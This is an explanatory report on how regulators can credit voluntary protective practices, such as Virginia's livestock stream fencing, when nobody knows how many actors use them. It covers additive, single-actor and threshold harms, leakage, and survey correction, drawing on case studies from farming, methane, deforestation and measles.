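# How regulators should treat voluntary protective practices when nobody has measured how many use them

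## Voluntary practices and the missing count of who uses them

A voluntary protective practice is something people or firms do to make a risky activity safer, though no law requires it. Regulators in many fields have to decide whether to count such practices as partly dealing with a danger or to act as if nobody had done anything about it. The decision is fairly easy when they know how well a practice works and how many people follow it, but often they know only how well it works.

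Farm fences in Virginia are a simple example. Cattle that graze beside a stream walk into it to drink, trample the banks and foul the water. Soil, nitrogen and phosphorus then wash down to the Chesapeake Bay, where they cloud the water, feed algae and use up the oxygen that fish and oysters need. The Chesapeake Bay Commission's *Healthy Livestock* describes the remedy, livestock exclusion, as fencing plus another water source that draws the animals away from the stream. The federal government requires the states around the Bay to cut this pollution, and Virginia's clean-up plan depends on stream fencing for 11.8 percent of the nitrogen cuts it assigns to agriculture. State officials rank the method among the most cost-effective things a farmer can do for the Bay.

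Virginia does not know how many farmers have fenced their streams, because its count comes from its subsidy records. Since 1984 the state has run a cost-share programme that reimburses farmers for such practices, and it covers 60 to 100 percent of the cost of a stream fence. *Virginia's Agricultural Cost-Share Program to Improve Water Quality* (2026), a report by the legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, explains that local staff must check the work before they pay for it. The state then reports the practice to the federal government to count toward the clean-up goals. A farmer who buys the posts and wire without help does not go through this process, and the fence may never be entered in a database.

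Virginia's Secretary of Agriculture and Forestry and Secretary of Natural and Historic Resources, in their *Progress Report of the Chapters 735 and 736 (2023) Stakeholder Advisory Group* (2025), reported about 38,000 acres of livestock exclusion in 2024, or 53 percent of the plan's target. They warned that the tracking systems probably miss a high number of stream fences. Some of the missing fences are self-funded. The federal farm conservation agency pays for others, but its staff log them only as "fencing", so nobody can tell a fence along a stream from one along a property line. A fence also drops out of the count when its contract or assumed lifespan ends, even if it still stands and keeps cattle out.

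Virginia officials may have to impose stream fencing on farmers without knowing how many already have it. The Code of Virginia's *Bovine livestock stream exclusion* section, passed in 2020, would require anyone who pastures 20 or more cattle in the Bay watershed to keep them out of every perennial stream, meaning one that flows all year. Under the Code's *Effective date* section, the rule takes effect only if the two secretaries jointly find, on or after July 1, 2028, that the state has not met its clean-up commitments. Virginia can meet those commitments through any mix of practices, so the amount of fencing alone will not determine whether the rule takes effect.

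### The basic terms

Virginia officials use the word "voluntary" in two ways. They call the whole cost-share programme voluntary because no farmer has to join it. But in a survey of farmers, they limited the word to practices "carried out at the producer's own expense", including once-subsidised practices that the farmer has kept up since the contract ended. The wider sense is more useful here, so a voluntary practice means a protective practice that no rule enforces against the individual firm or person who might use it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) draws roughly the same line in its guidance on air pollution plans.

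A practice can be voluntary whether or not the government encourages it. Luis Inaraja Vera's *Voluntary Regulation* (2025) defines voluntary regulation as government initiatives that guide behaviour by persuasion instead of mandates. A fence that a farmer chooses to build is a voluntary practice with or without a subsidy, but voluntary regulation is involved only when the government has encouraged it.

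Many voluntary practices are also low-impact practices, which do less harm than the usual way of carrying on the same activity. For example, a farmer who fences cattle out of a stream still raises cattle but does less harm to the stream.

Adoption is the share of actors who use a practice, and coverage is the share of the total hazard that those actors would cause without it. People easily confuse the two, which can differ greatly. Suppose a valley has 100 cattle farms, of which 80 are small and fenced and 20 are large and unfenced. If no farm had fences, the small farms would cause 30 percent of the valley's pollution and the large ones 70 percent. Adoption is then 80 percent but coverage is 30 percent, and a regulator who had heard only the first figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

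Efficacy is the fraction of an actor's hazard that the practice removes when the actor uses it properly. If cattle walk through a gap in a fence, the farmer has used the practice improperly, and the efficacy of fencing is unchanged. Protection for the valley as a whole is roughly the product of coverage and efficacy.

A baseline is a regulator's estimate of what conditions would be like without a new rule, including practices already in use. Virginia uses something like a baseline to estimate how much money its farm programme needs. Officials take the practices that the clean-up plan calls for, subtract the ones on record, and estimate the cost of the rest. If a farmer has built a fence that isn't on record, the state budgets for it as if someone still had to build it. In the *2025 Chesapeake Bay and Virginia Waters Clean-Up Plan* (2025), Virginia's Secretary of Natural and Historic Resources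 put the need at more than $1.7 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2032, counting state, federal and farmers' own money.

Credit is the amount of protection a regulator counts from a voluntary practice when deciding what else to require. In the Chesapeake Bay clean-up, states report their practices to the partnership of federal and state agencies that runs it, and the partnership's staff enter them in a computer model of the pollution that reaches the Bay. In a draft framework, the Chesapeake Bay Program (2014) required verification of any practice that a state reports for credit, and suggested statistical sampling to verify those that farmers pay for themselves.

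A backstop is an enforceable commitment to make up the shortfall if a voluntary practice delivers less than the regulator counted. Virginia's dormant fencing rule is a loose example. Its start is delayed by a year for each year the state does not fully fund the cost-share programme, and JLARC's auditors point out that the law does not clearly define how much progress would be enough to avoid the rule.

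### Why adoption goes unmeasured

The simplest reason for the missing count is that nobody has to report these practices. Agencies count permits, grants and contracts, so a practice that needs none of these generates no paperwork. Pennsylvania, the Bay's other big farming state, was decades into the clean-up before officials documented what farmers had done at their own expense. *BMP Verification*, by the state's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP), describes a 2016 survey as the first official documentation that many farmers had paid for best management practices (BMPs) themselves. The Chesapeake Bay Program has likewise accepted, in its guidance on farm practices, that tracking has to extend beyond agency incentive schemes to what farmers do privately.

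The number of farms also makes voluntary practices harder to count. Sewage works are few and hold permits, and each reports its own discharge, so Virginia can publish a table with a line for every plant. Pennsylvania's part of the Bay watershed alone has 33,600 active farms, by Pennsylvania DEP's count. In Virginia, 47 local conservation districts are responsible for inspecting farms. Most have two to four people working on the cost-share programme, and they spend their time on farmers who have applied for money.

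Secrecy may also help explain the missing count. How much fertiliser goes on which field is business information, and a neighbour or a campaign group could use it in a complaint. Lawmakers often respect this worry. If Virginia's dormant law takes effect, it will also require larger crop farms in the Bay watershed to keep nutrient management plans, which set out how much fertiliser and manure to spread, and when and where. State officials could ask to see a plan, but the Code of Virginia exempts what they collect from mandatory release under the state's freedom of information law. The regulator would be informed, but outsiders would be unable to check. In an industry where no such law exists, the regulator may know no more than anyone else. Even a friendly survey has to handle this information carefully. When Goerlich, Bryant and colleagues (2021) sent agents to check what farmers had reported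 for *An Analysis of the Virginia Farm Voluntary Agricultural Best Management Practices Inventory*, they kept the farmers' answers from the agents to protect confidentiality.

Some practices also leave no visible trace. A field where the farmer splits the fertiliser into smaller doses looks much like any other. Pennsylvania DEP officials who wanted to verify practices by non-intrusive methods chose just six as best suited to them. Stream fencing is easier to see. For *Livestock Fencing in the Shenandoah Valley*, the Environmental Integrity Project laid satellite images over county tax maps and the EPA's stream maps to estimate how many of the valley's farms had fenced their streams. Virginia still has no full count of stream fencing, even though it is among the more countable practices.

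AI safety raises the same problem. Companies that build advanced AI systems have adopted safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. In many places no law requires these practices, and outsiders can rarely check them. A government writing rules for these companies has to decide how much protection to assume is already in place, though here the companies are few and secrecy is the larger obstacle.

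### Five ways to respond

A regulator who knows that a practice works, but not how many people use it, can count it in full, in part, or not at all; require people to report whether they use it; or require them to use it. Regulators often combine these responses, and each one risks a different mistake.

Full credit means planning as if everyone who ought to use the practice does. Regulators may then rely on protection that does not exist, and the error is hard to spot because the totals add up and nobody sees a reason to ask for more. This can happen even where there is paperwork. Virginia pays farmers to plant cover crops, which hold the soil in place over winter, on condition that the plants cover at least 60 percent of the ground. JLARC's auditors found that local staff check this in widely varying ways and may be reluctant to cancel an award to someone who made an honest effort, so the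 state may be recording more pollution reduction than it gets. Full credit can also count a fence twice if it was standing when the regulator drew up the baseline and is later recorded as new progress.

A regulator who gives no credit for uncounted voluntary practices will never overstate protection, but may require or budget for protection that people already provide. In fiscal year 2026 about 36 percent of the money for Virginia's cost-share programme, some $79 million, went uncommitted, according to WHRO's *Virginia agricultural pollution control program struggles to spend its cash* (2026). The auditors blame wary farmers and, above all, a shortage of people to do the work. A third cause could be that some farmers had already fenced their streams, but without a count nobody can say how much this contributed. Withholding credit also has a political downside. Pennsylvania's agriculture secretary,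 Russell Redding, complained in the Pennsylvania Department of Agriculture's *Pennsylvania Invests $5.5 Million in Projects to Improve Regional Waterways* that in the federal models "our farmers don't always get credit for the work they are doing". Still, withholding credit has the advantage of leaving the burden of proof with the farmers and states best able to supply the proof.

Discounted credit is a compromise between full credit and none. The regulator might count half the claimed effect, or count all of it for a limited time, as the Bay partnership does. PACD (2017), the Pennsylvania Association of Conservation Districts, explains that a manure store built to federal standards earns credit for 15 years, after which someone must confirm that it still exists and works before the credit can continue. No measurement supports either discount, so halving the claimed effect only produces another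 unmeasured figure, and once a figure is in the rules people tend to stop asking where it came from. A time limit also cuts an ageing fence from full credit to none on a fixed date, even though nothing has changed in the field.

A duty to report asks less of people than a mandate does, and in principle it produces the missing number. But the regulator may spend years collecting information that arrives too late or would not have changed the decision, while the harm continues. The paperwork burdens small operators most, and some people will overstate what they do if nobody checks the forms. Virginia has not required its farmers to report. It has asked them to fill in voluntary surveys, the latest open from May 2025 to June 2026. In *Chapter 214* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly instead required officials to report each year, including percentages for stream exclusion compared with what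 the clean-up plan requires. Farmers don't have to supply data for those reports, and the percentages measure progress toward a target, not the share of farms that have fences.

A regulator that mandates a practice still needs to know how many people already use it, even though everyone must then comply. If most already do, the inspections, forms and disputes add little protection, and without a count the regulator cannot tell whether that is the case. It also needs to know who uses the practice in order to enforce the mandate. Inaraja Vera points out that regulators sometimes lack the information for enforcement and would find it too costly to obtain, and treats this as a reason to consider persuasion instead. Virginia would face this problem immediately. Officials would have to work out which properties pasture 20 or more cattle beside a perennial stream, using a stream map whose method,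 by law, could not require field checks. Then they would have to find out which of those properties already had a fence.

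## How much protection partial adoption gives

How much it matters that a regulator doesn't know who uses a practice depends on how the harm happens. Pollution from many farms adds up, so each farm that fences its livestock out of streams helps a little. Other harms can be caused by a single careless actor. Epidemics stay small while enough people are immune and spread quickly once too few are.

### Harms that add up

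Suppose a regulator knew everything about the cattle farms in one valley. Each farm has a hazard share, h, which is the fraction of the valley's pollution it would cause if nobody had fences, so the shares add up to 1. Its use, u, is the fraction of that hazard to which the farmer properly applies the practice: 0 with no fence, 1 with a sound fence along the whole stream, something in between if cattle still reach part of the water. If fencing has an efficacy of e on that farm, it removes u × e of the farm's own pollution, which is h × u × e of the valley's. Adding up all n farms gives the protection formula:

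share of harm removed = h₁u₁e₁ + h₂u₂e₂ + … + hₙuₙeₙ

If the farms are identical and every adopter uses the practice fully, the formula simplifies to adoption times efficacy. If a practice is 75 percent effective and nobody knows how many farms use it, it could remove anywhere from zero to 75 percent of the harm. More research on efficacy barely helps, because a trial that raised the estimate from 75 to 80 percent would raise the top of the range and leave the bottom at zero.

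Even an exact count of adopters shows how much harm has fallen only if the actors pose similar hazards. Suppose eight of ten firms use a practice that cuts the harm from each by 75 percent. Multiplying adoption by efficacy gives a 60 percent fall in total harm (0.8 × 0.75). But if the other two firms carry 60 percent of the hazard, the adopters carry only 40 percent, and harm falls by 30 percent (0.4 × 0.75). If the other two carry 2 percent of the hazard, harm falls by 73.5 percent (0.98 × 0.75).

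US air pollution forecasters use a version of this formula. The National Emissions Collaborative, which works with the EPA on emissions projections, multiplies the emissions cut from a control by how well the rule works in practice and by "rule penetration", the percentage of a category's emissions that come from facilities subject to the rule. This percentage measures coverage rather than adoption. For small scattered sources, federal reporting rules define penetration as the percentage of the category's activity that the controls cover. Activity is often easier to measure than emissions, but it gives the right answer only if every unit of activity would emit the same amount without controls.

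In oil and gas, voluntary adoption tends to be higher where production is already cleaner. Members of the UN Environment Programme's voluntary Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 commit to measure and report their leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and to set a target for cutting them. OGMP 2.0 (2026) put its members' share of world oil and gas production at around 45 percent, but the share was 99 percent in Norway, 9 percent in Turkmenistan and zero in Iran. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) analysis *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*, Norway emits the least methane per unit of output, and Turkmenistan and Venezuela emit by far the most. If members had emitted half as much methane per unit as other producers before they joined, their 45 percent of production would have accounted for only 29 percent of the industry's methane emissions.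 Saudi Arabia is one exception to the pattern, with no production in the partnership but fairly low emissions per unit by the IEA's estimates.

Company pledges of near-zero methane emissions covered less than 20 percent of world output in 2021 and now cover more than half, but the IEA still sees no sign that emissions are falling. The pledges may still have helped. Methane per unit of output has dropped by about 10 percent since 2019, while output has reached record highs. The formula gives the reduction in harm compared with what would have happened without the practice, and that reduction can be large even in a year when total harm rises.

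Harm can also fall steeply for reasons unrelated to the practice. By 2020, pledges not to buy palm oil from newly cleared forest covered about 83 percent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) traced Indonesian plantations to the companies that owned the mills they supplied. Annual deforestation fell from 7.1 percent in 2001–2012 to 0.5 percent in 2018–2020 where the mill owner had made a pledge, and from 7.1 to 0.6 percent where the owner had made none. Suppliers had kept the pledges, but the researchers concluded that wider economic and policy conditions had caused the fall. A regulator who multiplied the 83 percent by an assumed efficacy would have credited the pledges with protection they did not provide.

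### Harms that one actor can cause alone

Now suppose that ten laboratories work with a dangerous virus and that a leak from any one of them could start an epidemic. Each has a 2 percent chance of a severe accident every year, and a safety practice cuts this to 0.5 percent. If accidents are independent, the chance that no laboratory has one is the product of each laboratory's chance of avoiding one. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

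1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

where p₁ to p₁₀ are the laboratories' separate yearly chances.

| Laboratories using the practice | Chance of at least one accident in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 87% |
| Eight | 7.7% | 55% |
| Nine | 6.3% | 48% |
| Ten | 4.9% | 39% |

Eight adopters cut the yearly risk by 58 percent, almost the same as the 60 percent that the additive formula would give, because small probabilities nearly add. But a regulator should judge the remaining risk differently from remaining pollution. A valley with 40 percent of its old pollution is cleaner, but if a single accident would be a catastrophe, a 55 percent chance of one within ten years is still bad, however far the risk has fallen. The two laboratories without the practice account for about half of the remaining risk, since together they are as likely to have an accident as the other eight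 combined.

Hold-outs matter more when they are riskier than the other laboratories. If one of the two hold-outs had a 20 percent yearly chance of an accident instead of 2 percent, the total for all ten laboratories would be 24.7 percent, higher than if each had a 2 percent risk and none used the practice. The total would still be 20 percent if the other nine shut down. If the riskier laboratory adopted the practice and cut its risk to 5 percent, the total would fall to 10.6 percent.

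Independence is a strong assumption. If all the laboratories bought the same faulty air filter, accidents would tend to cluster. Years with at least one accident would be rarer, but some of those years would have several. Wide adoption of a single practice can create this kind of shared weakness.

### Harms with a threshold

Measles vaccination is the standard example of a threshold. US schools require it, but parents can obtain exemptions, so coverage depends partly on choice. Where nobody is immune, one infected person gives measles to R₀ others on average, and epidemiologists usually put R₀ between 12 and 18. If a fraction v of people are immune, each case leads to only R₀ × (1 − v) new ones. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which requires v to exceed 1 − 1/R₀. For measles, 92 to 94 percent of people must be immune, as Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019) explain in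 *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*. Above the threshold, unvaccinated people are mostly safe too, because the virus seldom reaches them.

Vaccines do not work for everyone, so more people must be vaccinated than need to be immune. The adoption required is the immunity threshold divided by the vaccine's efficacy. (Health agencies call the vaccinated share "coverage"; this report calls it adoption.) *Dynamic Models of Within-Herd Transmission and Recommendation for Vaccination Coverage Requirement* applies this calculation to African swine fever in Vietnamese pigs. Two doses of measles vaccine are about 97 percent effective (Michaud 2026, *Measles Elimination Status*, an explainer for the health policy organisation KFF). With an R₀ of 15, the threshold is 93.3 percent immune, which requires vaccinating about 96 percent of people. A vaccine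 that was only 80 percent effective could not reach that threshold even if everyone were vaccinated.

Near a threshold, small changes in adoption can have large effects. US kindergarten vaccination against measles fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.4 percent in 2025–26. If measles were an additive harm, this would have reduced protection by less than three percentage points. On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization ruled that the United States had lost its measles elimination status, because one chain of infection had lasted more than a year. IBTimes UK's *Measles Elimination Status Explained* (2026) gives 6,039 confirmed cases for 2026 up to 24 November, against 2,289 in all of 2025. Falling vaccination is one cause, and Michaud also points to cuts in public health funding and staff and to mixed messages from federal officials.

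Vaccination rates also vary widely around the national average. Michaud reports that kindergarten rates ran from 75.2 percent in Idaho to 98.9 percent in West Virginia. To test how much clustering matters, Truelove and colleagues simulated the arrival of one infected person in a population of 100,000 in which 95 percent were immune. The chance of an outbreak was practically zero when the other 5 percent were scattered at random, but 23 percent when they lived in tight clusters, because susceptible people were then more likely to meet one another. In 2014, an outbreak in an Amish community in Ohio reached 380 cases. More than 92 percent of the state's kindergartners were vaccinated, but the rate among the Amish may have been as low as 8 percent.

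### When the hazard moves

So far the hazard has stayed with the actor who creates it, but in a market it can move, because a customer or supplier turned away by a careful firm may go to a careless one. The Amazon Soy Moratorium is an example. Under this voluntary pact, traders who bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy agreed not to buy any grown on land cleared after July 2008. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct clearing for new soy fell to nearly zero.

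The pact worked partly because farmers on newly cleared land had few other buyers. Mongabay's *To be effective zero deforestation pledges need a critical mass study shows* (2022) describes research that found deforestation more than halved in municipalities where most traders had signed. This is another kind of threshold, since a pledge by a few buyers changes little if farmers can sell to someone else.

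*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) used an economic model of world trade and land use to estimate the pact's effects from 2011 to 2016. In the model, the pact prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing where it applied, but 53 percent of that reappeared elsewhere in Brazil and another 3 percent abroad, leaving a net saving of about 180,000 hectares. Displacement within Brazil was high because the areas where signatories held at least 75 percent of the market contained only 10 percent of the country's forest. These estimates assume that the pact bound farmers wherever signatories held at least 75 percent of the market.

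To allow for displacement, a regulator can multiply the protection formula's result by 1 − d, where d is the fraction of the avoided harm that turns up elsewhere. In the ten-firm example, if half the avoided harm moved elsewhere, the 30 percent cut would shrink to 15 percent. The fraction may change as adoption changes. Most traders left the moratorium in early 2026, after Brazilian states withdrew tax incentives from companies with such commitments. Rausch and colleagues expect that if a few traders continue alone, soy from newly cleared land will flow to less strict buyers.

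Hazard can also move within a supply chain. After meat-packers in the Brazilian Amazon began to monitor the ranches they bought from directly, those ranches cleared less forest. But *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* describes widespread cattle laundering, in which ranches that break the rules sell to ranches that comply. The meat-packers' commitments have had little effect on overall deforestation.

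Partial adoption sometimes reduces harm outside the adopting group too. The IEA considered what would happen if the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and China accepted only low-methane fuel. Exporters could meet the standard by selling their dirtier fuel at home or in unregulated markets, but if they cleaned up all their exports instead, world methane emissions would fall by 17 million tonnes. With spillovers like that, displacement (d) is negative and the simple formula understates the protection.

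### Careless use and risk compensation

An actor who has adopted a practice may use it badly or only part of the time. Under the federal reporting rules, states estimate the percentage of time or activity for which a pollution control works as designed. According to the rules, breakdowns and upsets typically keep that figure below 100 percent. If the eight adopters in the ten-firm example used their practice properly only 70 percent of the time, harm would fall by 21 percent instead of 30. In the laboratory example, ten laboratories that each neglect the practice a tenth of the time leave a yearly risk of 6.3 percent, the same as nine that always follow it and one that never does.

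At the extreme, companies adopt a practice only on paper. Companies had zero-deforestation policies for soy in both the Amazon and the Cerrado, the savanna that borders it. According to research that Mongabay describes, direct clearing for soy in the Cerrado could have been 46 percent lower between 2006 and 2015 if companies had carried out their policies as effectively there as in the Amazon.

People who use a protection properly may also take more risk because they feel safer, which is called risk compensation. If a practice has efficacy e and people increase the risky activity by a fraction c, the fraction of harm removed is 1 − (1 − e)(1 + c). With an efficacy of 75 percent, 10 percent more activity lowers the harm removed only to 72.5 percent, and people would have to quadruple the activity to cancel the benefit. With an efficacy of 10 percent, an increase of about 11 percent cancels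 it. Risk compensation is therefore a much better argument against relying on weak practices than against relying on strong ones.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on the streets of Paris in 2021. Experimenters with or without a surgical mask asked more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions from a metre away and recorded how close they came. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer to a masked person, so people can take more risk because of somebody else's precaution. The team then modelled infection under pessimistic assumptions, including a mask that only halved the risk and a 15-centimetre loss of distance, and the mask still gave a net benefit in every case.

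Studies disagree about whether people compensated for wearing masks during the pandemic by taking other risks. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that Americans spent less time at home once they had to wear masks, but a study set in the Netherlands, *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, found no such response. The systematic review *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* judged the findings on mobility inconclusive, with somewhat more evidence that mask policies increased movement than that they reduced it. A regulator therefore has little reason to assume that risk compensation cancels a practice's benefit, or that it never occurs.

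### Which unknown matters most

For additive harms, it is most useful to find out whether the largest sources use the practice. In the ten-firm example, assuming equal sizes within each group, adoption by one of the two large firms changes total harm by 22.5 percentage points, while adoption by one of the eight smaller firms changes it by 3.75 points. A regulator with time for only two inspections should visit the two large firms, even though it would learn almost nothing about adoption across the industry.

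When a single actor could cause the entire harm, the regulator most needs to know which actors have not adopted the practice and how dangerous each one is. An industry average can hide the one laboratory that accounts for most of the risk. Once nearly everyone has adopted the practice, lapses among adopters account for most of the remaining risk.

When there is a threshold, the protection that partial adoption gives depends on how far adoption is from it. In simulations by Truelove and colleagues, tight clustering made an outbreak only 1.4 times as likely when 85 percent of people were immune, but more than 20 times as likely at 95 percent. The overall level of adoption therefore matters most well below the threshold, while the location of the people who have not adopted matters most close to it. The threshold can be reached only if the practice is effective enough.

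If customers or suppliers can easily switch, the regulator also needs to know how much of the market non-adopters could take over. If ten percent of buyers are non-adopters, they may be too few to matter when they are at capacity, but they may undo much of the benefit if they can expand.

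## How adoption is counted, and how counts go wrong

To count the users of a voluntary practice, a regulator can ask people, visit a sample of them, look up what they have bought, track them from a distance or read what they publish. Each method measures something slightly different from use of the practice, so two careful counts can differ widely. In 2011, farmers' own answers put the share of New Zealand dairy farms that kept all their cattle out of streams at 84 percent, while an independent check put it at 42 percent.

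### Asking people

A survey is usually the cheapest method, and it may be the only one for practices that leave no visible trace. Its results are wrong when people exaggerate, forget, or misunderstand the question. It also misses everyone who does not reply, and people proud of what they do have more reason to reply than people who fear a fine.

New Zealand relied on a survey for most of a decade to track how well dairy cattle were kept out of waterways. In 2003 Fonterra, a dairy company owned by its farmers, signed the *Dairying and Clean Streams Accord* with regional councils and two ministries. They aimed to keep dairy cattle out of 50 percent of streams, rivers and lakes by 2007 and 90 percent by 2012. A stream qualified if it flowed all year, was wider than a stride and was more than ankle-deep. The accord was not legally binding, and its progress figures came from Fonterra's annual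 survey, in which farmers assessed their own performance.

In Scoop's *Dairying and Clean Streams Accord Year Six Snapshot Released*, a press release about the 2008/09 season, Murray Sherwin, the head of the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry, acknowledged the need to verify these data. The ministry later commissioned the independent *Stock Exclusion Survey Report*, for which a technician looked at a random sample of farms. Scoop's *Improving fresh water quality is the common goal* (2011), a joint release by the Accord's partners, gives both results. By the farmers' account, 84 percent of farms kept cattle out of qualifying streams. The independent survey found that 42 percent of farms did so completely, and that 78 percent of the length of qualifying streams was protected.

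Much of the argument that followed was about whether to count farms or stream length. A farm with two kilometres of stream and a 100-metre gap in the fence fails the whole-farm test, yet 95 percent of its stream is protected. Fish & Game New Zealand, which represents anglers and hunters, compared the two whole-farm figures in Scoop's *Audit raises concerns over 'clean streams' credibility* and concluded that industry self-policing had failed. But the Accord's target was for streams, and the figure for stream length, 78 percent, is much closer to the 90 percent target than the 42 percent figure for farms. Stream length is also a closer measure of coverage, which matters more for pollution. The choice of unit can't explain the difference between 84 and 42 percent, because both figures describe whole farms. Many farmers with a gap somewhere in their fencing probably answered yes.

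An earlier regional check gave a similar result. Waikato Regional Council (2010) estimated that 21 percent of the wider streams on the region's dairy farms were inaccessible to stock, while 78 percent of those farms had reported excluding stock completely. Both figures could be right only if the other 22 percent of farms had at least 79 percent of the streams.

The ministry responded mildly. Its deputy director general, Paul Stocks, said the study showed the benefit of third-party audits. The final progress report, for 2011–12, gave 87 percent, which the ministry's successor, MPI, called very close to the target in *Dairying and Clean Streams Accord snapshot released*, without mentioning the audit. Fonterra did more, announcing days before the audit came out that all its suppliers would have to finish fencing by June 2013 (RNZ, *Mixed report on clean dairying targets*, 2011). According to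 Farmers Weekly, the company made exclusion a condition of supply in 2012, with a goal of December 2013 and dispensations for farms where it was impractical. When the government moved to require exclusion in 2017, the industry body DairyNZ said in Scoop's *Dairy sector welcomes new freshwater rules* that 97.1 percent of dairy farmers already complied.

### Correcting for wrong answers

A regulator can correct a survey if it knows how often people answer wrongly. Suppose 60 percent of firms say they use a practice, and checks show that 20 percent of non-users say yes and 5 percent of users say no. If true adoption is a, the yeses come from 95 percent of users and 20 percent of non-users:

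0.60 = 0.95a + 0.20(1 − a)

Solving for a gives (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 53 percent. In general:

true adoption = (share who say yes − false-yes rate) ÷ (1 − false-no rate − false-yes rate)

We can check the answer with a group of 100 firms. About 53 use the practice, and 51 of them say they do. Nine of the 47 non-users also say they do, which makes 60 firms reporting use.

The adoption estimate depends heavily on the false-yes rate. If 10 percent of non-users said yes, true adoption would be 59 percent, and if 30 percent did, it would be 46 percent. The false-yes rate is easy to confuse with the share of yeses that are false. In the example, 20 percent of non-users say yes, but only about 9 of the 60 yeses, or 16 percent, are false. Putting 16 percent into the formula would give an adoption estimate of 56 percent.

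The formula can be worked backwards to estimate how inaccurate New Zealand's survey was. Suppose the two counts covered the same farms and every farmer with complete exclusion reported it. For the survey to find 84 percent when the true figure was 42 percent, 72 percent of the farmers without complete exclusion must also have answered yes. With a false-yes rate that high, the formula divides by only 0.28, so a one-point error in the survey changes the corrected figure by more than three points.

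The error rates from one survey may not apply to the next. Farmers may answer differently if they expect a subsidy, a fine or a new rule to depend on their answers, so a regulator needs to check the answers again when those consequences change.

### Visiting a random sample

Auditors who visit a site see the practice itself, at least on the day. If they choose sites at random, the regulator can also calculate how far chance might have misled them. When n firms out of a large industry are audited and a share a of them use the practice, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

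1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

| Firms audited | Margin of error | Range if the audit finds 53 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | 33–73% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 43–63% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 48–58% |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 points | 51–55% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many visits. The size of the industry hardly matters unless auditors visit a large part of it, in which case the margin is smaller than the table shows.

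A regulator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits by combining them with a survey. If thousands of firms answer the survey, it shows almost exactly what share say yes, and the audits only have to show how often the yes and no answers are wrong. In the worked example, 100 audits combined with a large survey would give a margin of error of about 6 points instead of 10.

Pennsylvania combined a questionnaire with farm visits in its 2016 survey of practices that farmers had paid for themselves. Royer, Shortle and Cook (2016) report in *An Analysis of the Pennsylvania Farm Conservation Practices Inventory* that their team at Penn State University sent the questionnaire to about 20,000 farmers and got 6,782 replies. Farm advisers then visited 711 randomly chosen respondents. The advisers did not know the farmers' answers, and they counted structures such as fences only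 if the structures met the Bay partnership's visual standards.

The farmers had mostly reported too little. Among the 711, 38 percent had reported a nutrient management plan for their row crops, but the advisers found one on 43 percent of the farms. About 9 percent of the farmers without a plan had reported one, and 23 percent of those with a plan had not. All the respondents reported a total of 253 miles of self-funded stream fencing. The estimate adjusted for what the advisers found was 434 miles, with a 95 percent range of 301 to 568.

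Buffers, the strips of grass or trees beside a stream, were the exception. Farmers reported 9,013 acres, but the estimate from the visits was only 6,770. The questionnaire had asked farmers to include buffers behind stream fences, while the advisers had learned to record those under fencing. The researchers suspected that this mismatch between the questionnaire and the visits caused the difference, rather than exaggeration by farmers.

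A single answer could also substantially change the totals. One farmer reported 11,000 more acres of row crops under a nutrient plan than the adviser found. Farmers over-reported by an average of 13 acres each with that farm included, but under-reported by 2 acres without it. The team excluded the farm, which raised the estimate for all 6,782 respondents from about 245,000 acres to about 350,000.

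Tetra Tech's *Assessment of Penn State University Survey of Farms in Pennsylvania* (2016), an independent review by a consulting firm, judged the survey largely accurate. Its figures also show that a high accuracy rate can mislead when few people use a practice. When farmers reported whether they had privately funded plans for hay fields written to a federal nutrient standard, 95 percent of their answers were right, mainly because most had no such plan and said so. But farm visits failed to confirm three-quarters of the yes answers, and only 23 percent of the farmers who had such a plan had reported it.

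The visits provided no information about farmers who never replied. The respondents made up a fifth of the farms in Pennsylvania's part of the watershed, and Tetra Tech thought the missing replies were a likely source of bias. Suppose 43 percent of respondents had a row-crop nutrient plan. Adoption there would be 9 percent if none of the other farms had one, and 88 percent if all of them did. The researchers therefore made no claim about farms that had not replied.

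They also recommended adjusting the buffers down but not adjusting the under-reported practices up, so Pennsylvania would claim 253 miles of fencing even though the best estimate was 434. Tetra Tech agreed. This made it unlikely that the state would get credit for fences that did not exist, but it left out many that probably did.

The Bay partnership's agriculture workgroup approved the method for crediting verified practices in December 2016. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Face-to-Face Meeting Summary* (2016) records one member's objection that the advisers had checked whether a farmer had a nutrient plan but not whether the farmer followed it. Another member asked whether they had confirmed that no public money had paid for the practices, since the state would already have counted subsidised ones. Royer replied that checking this on the farm would have been too burdensome. Pennsylvania's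 representative said the state would leave out unverified acres.

EPA's *Interim Evaluation of Pennsylvania's 2016-2017 Milestones Progress* (2017) found that the state was still off track, even with the new survey results in the Bay model. Pennsylvania needed to cut more than 19 million pounds of nitrogen to meet its 2017 target, including 16.6 million from farms. EPA kept the state's farm sector at "backstop actions", its strictest level of oversight.

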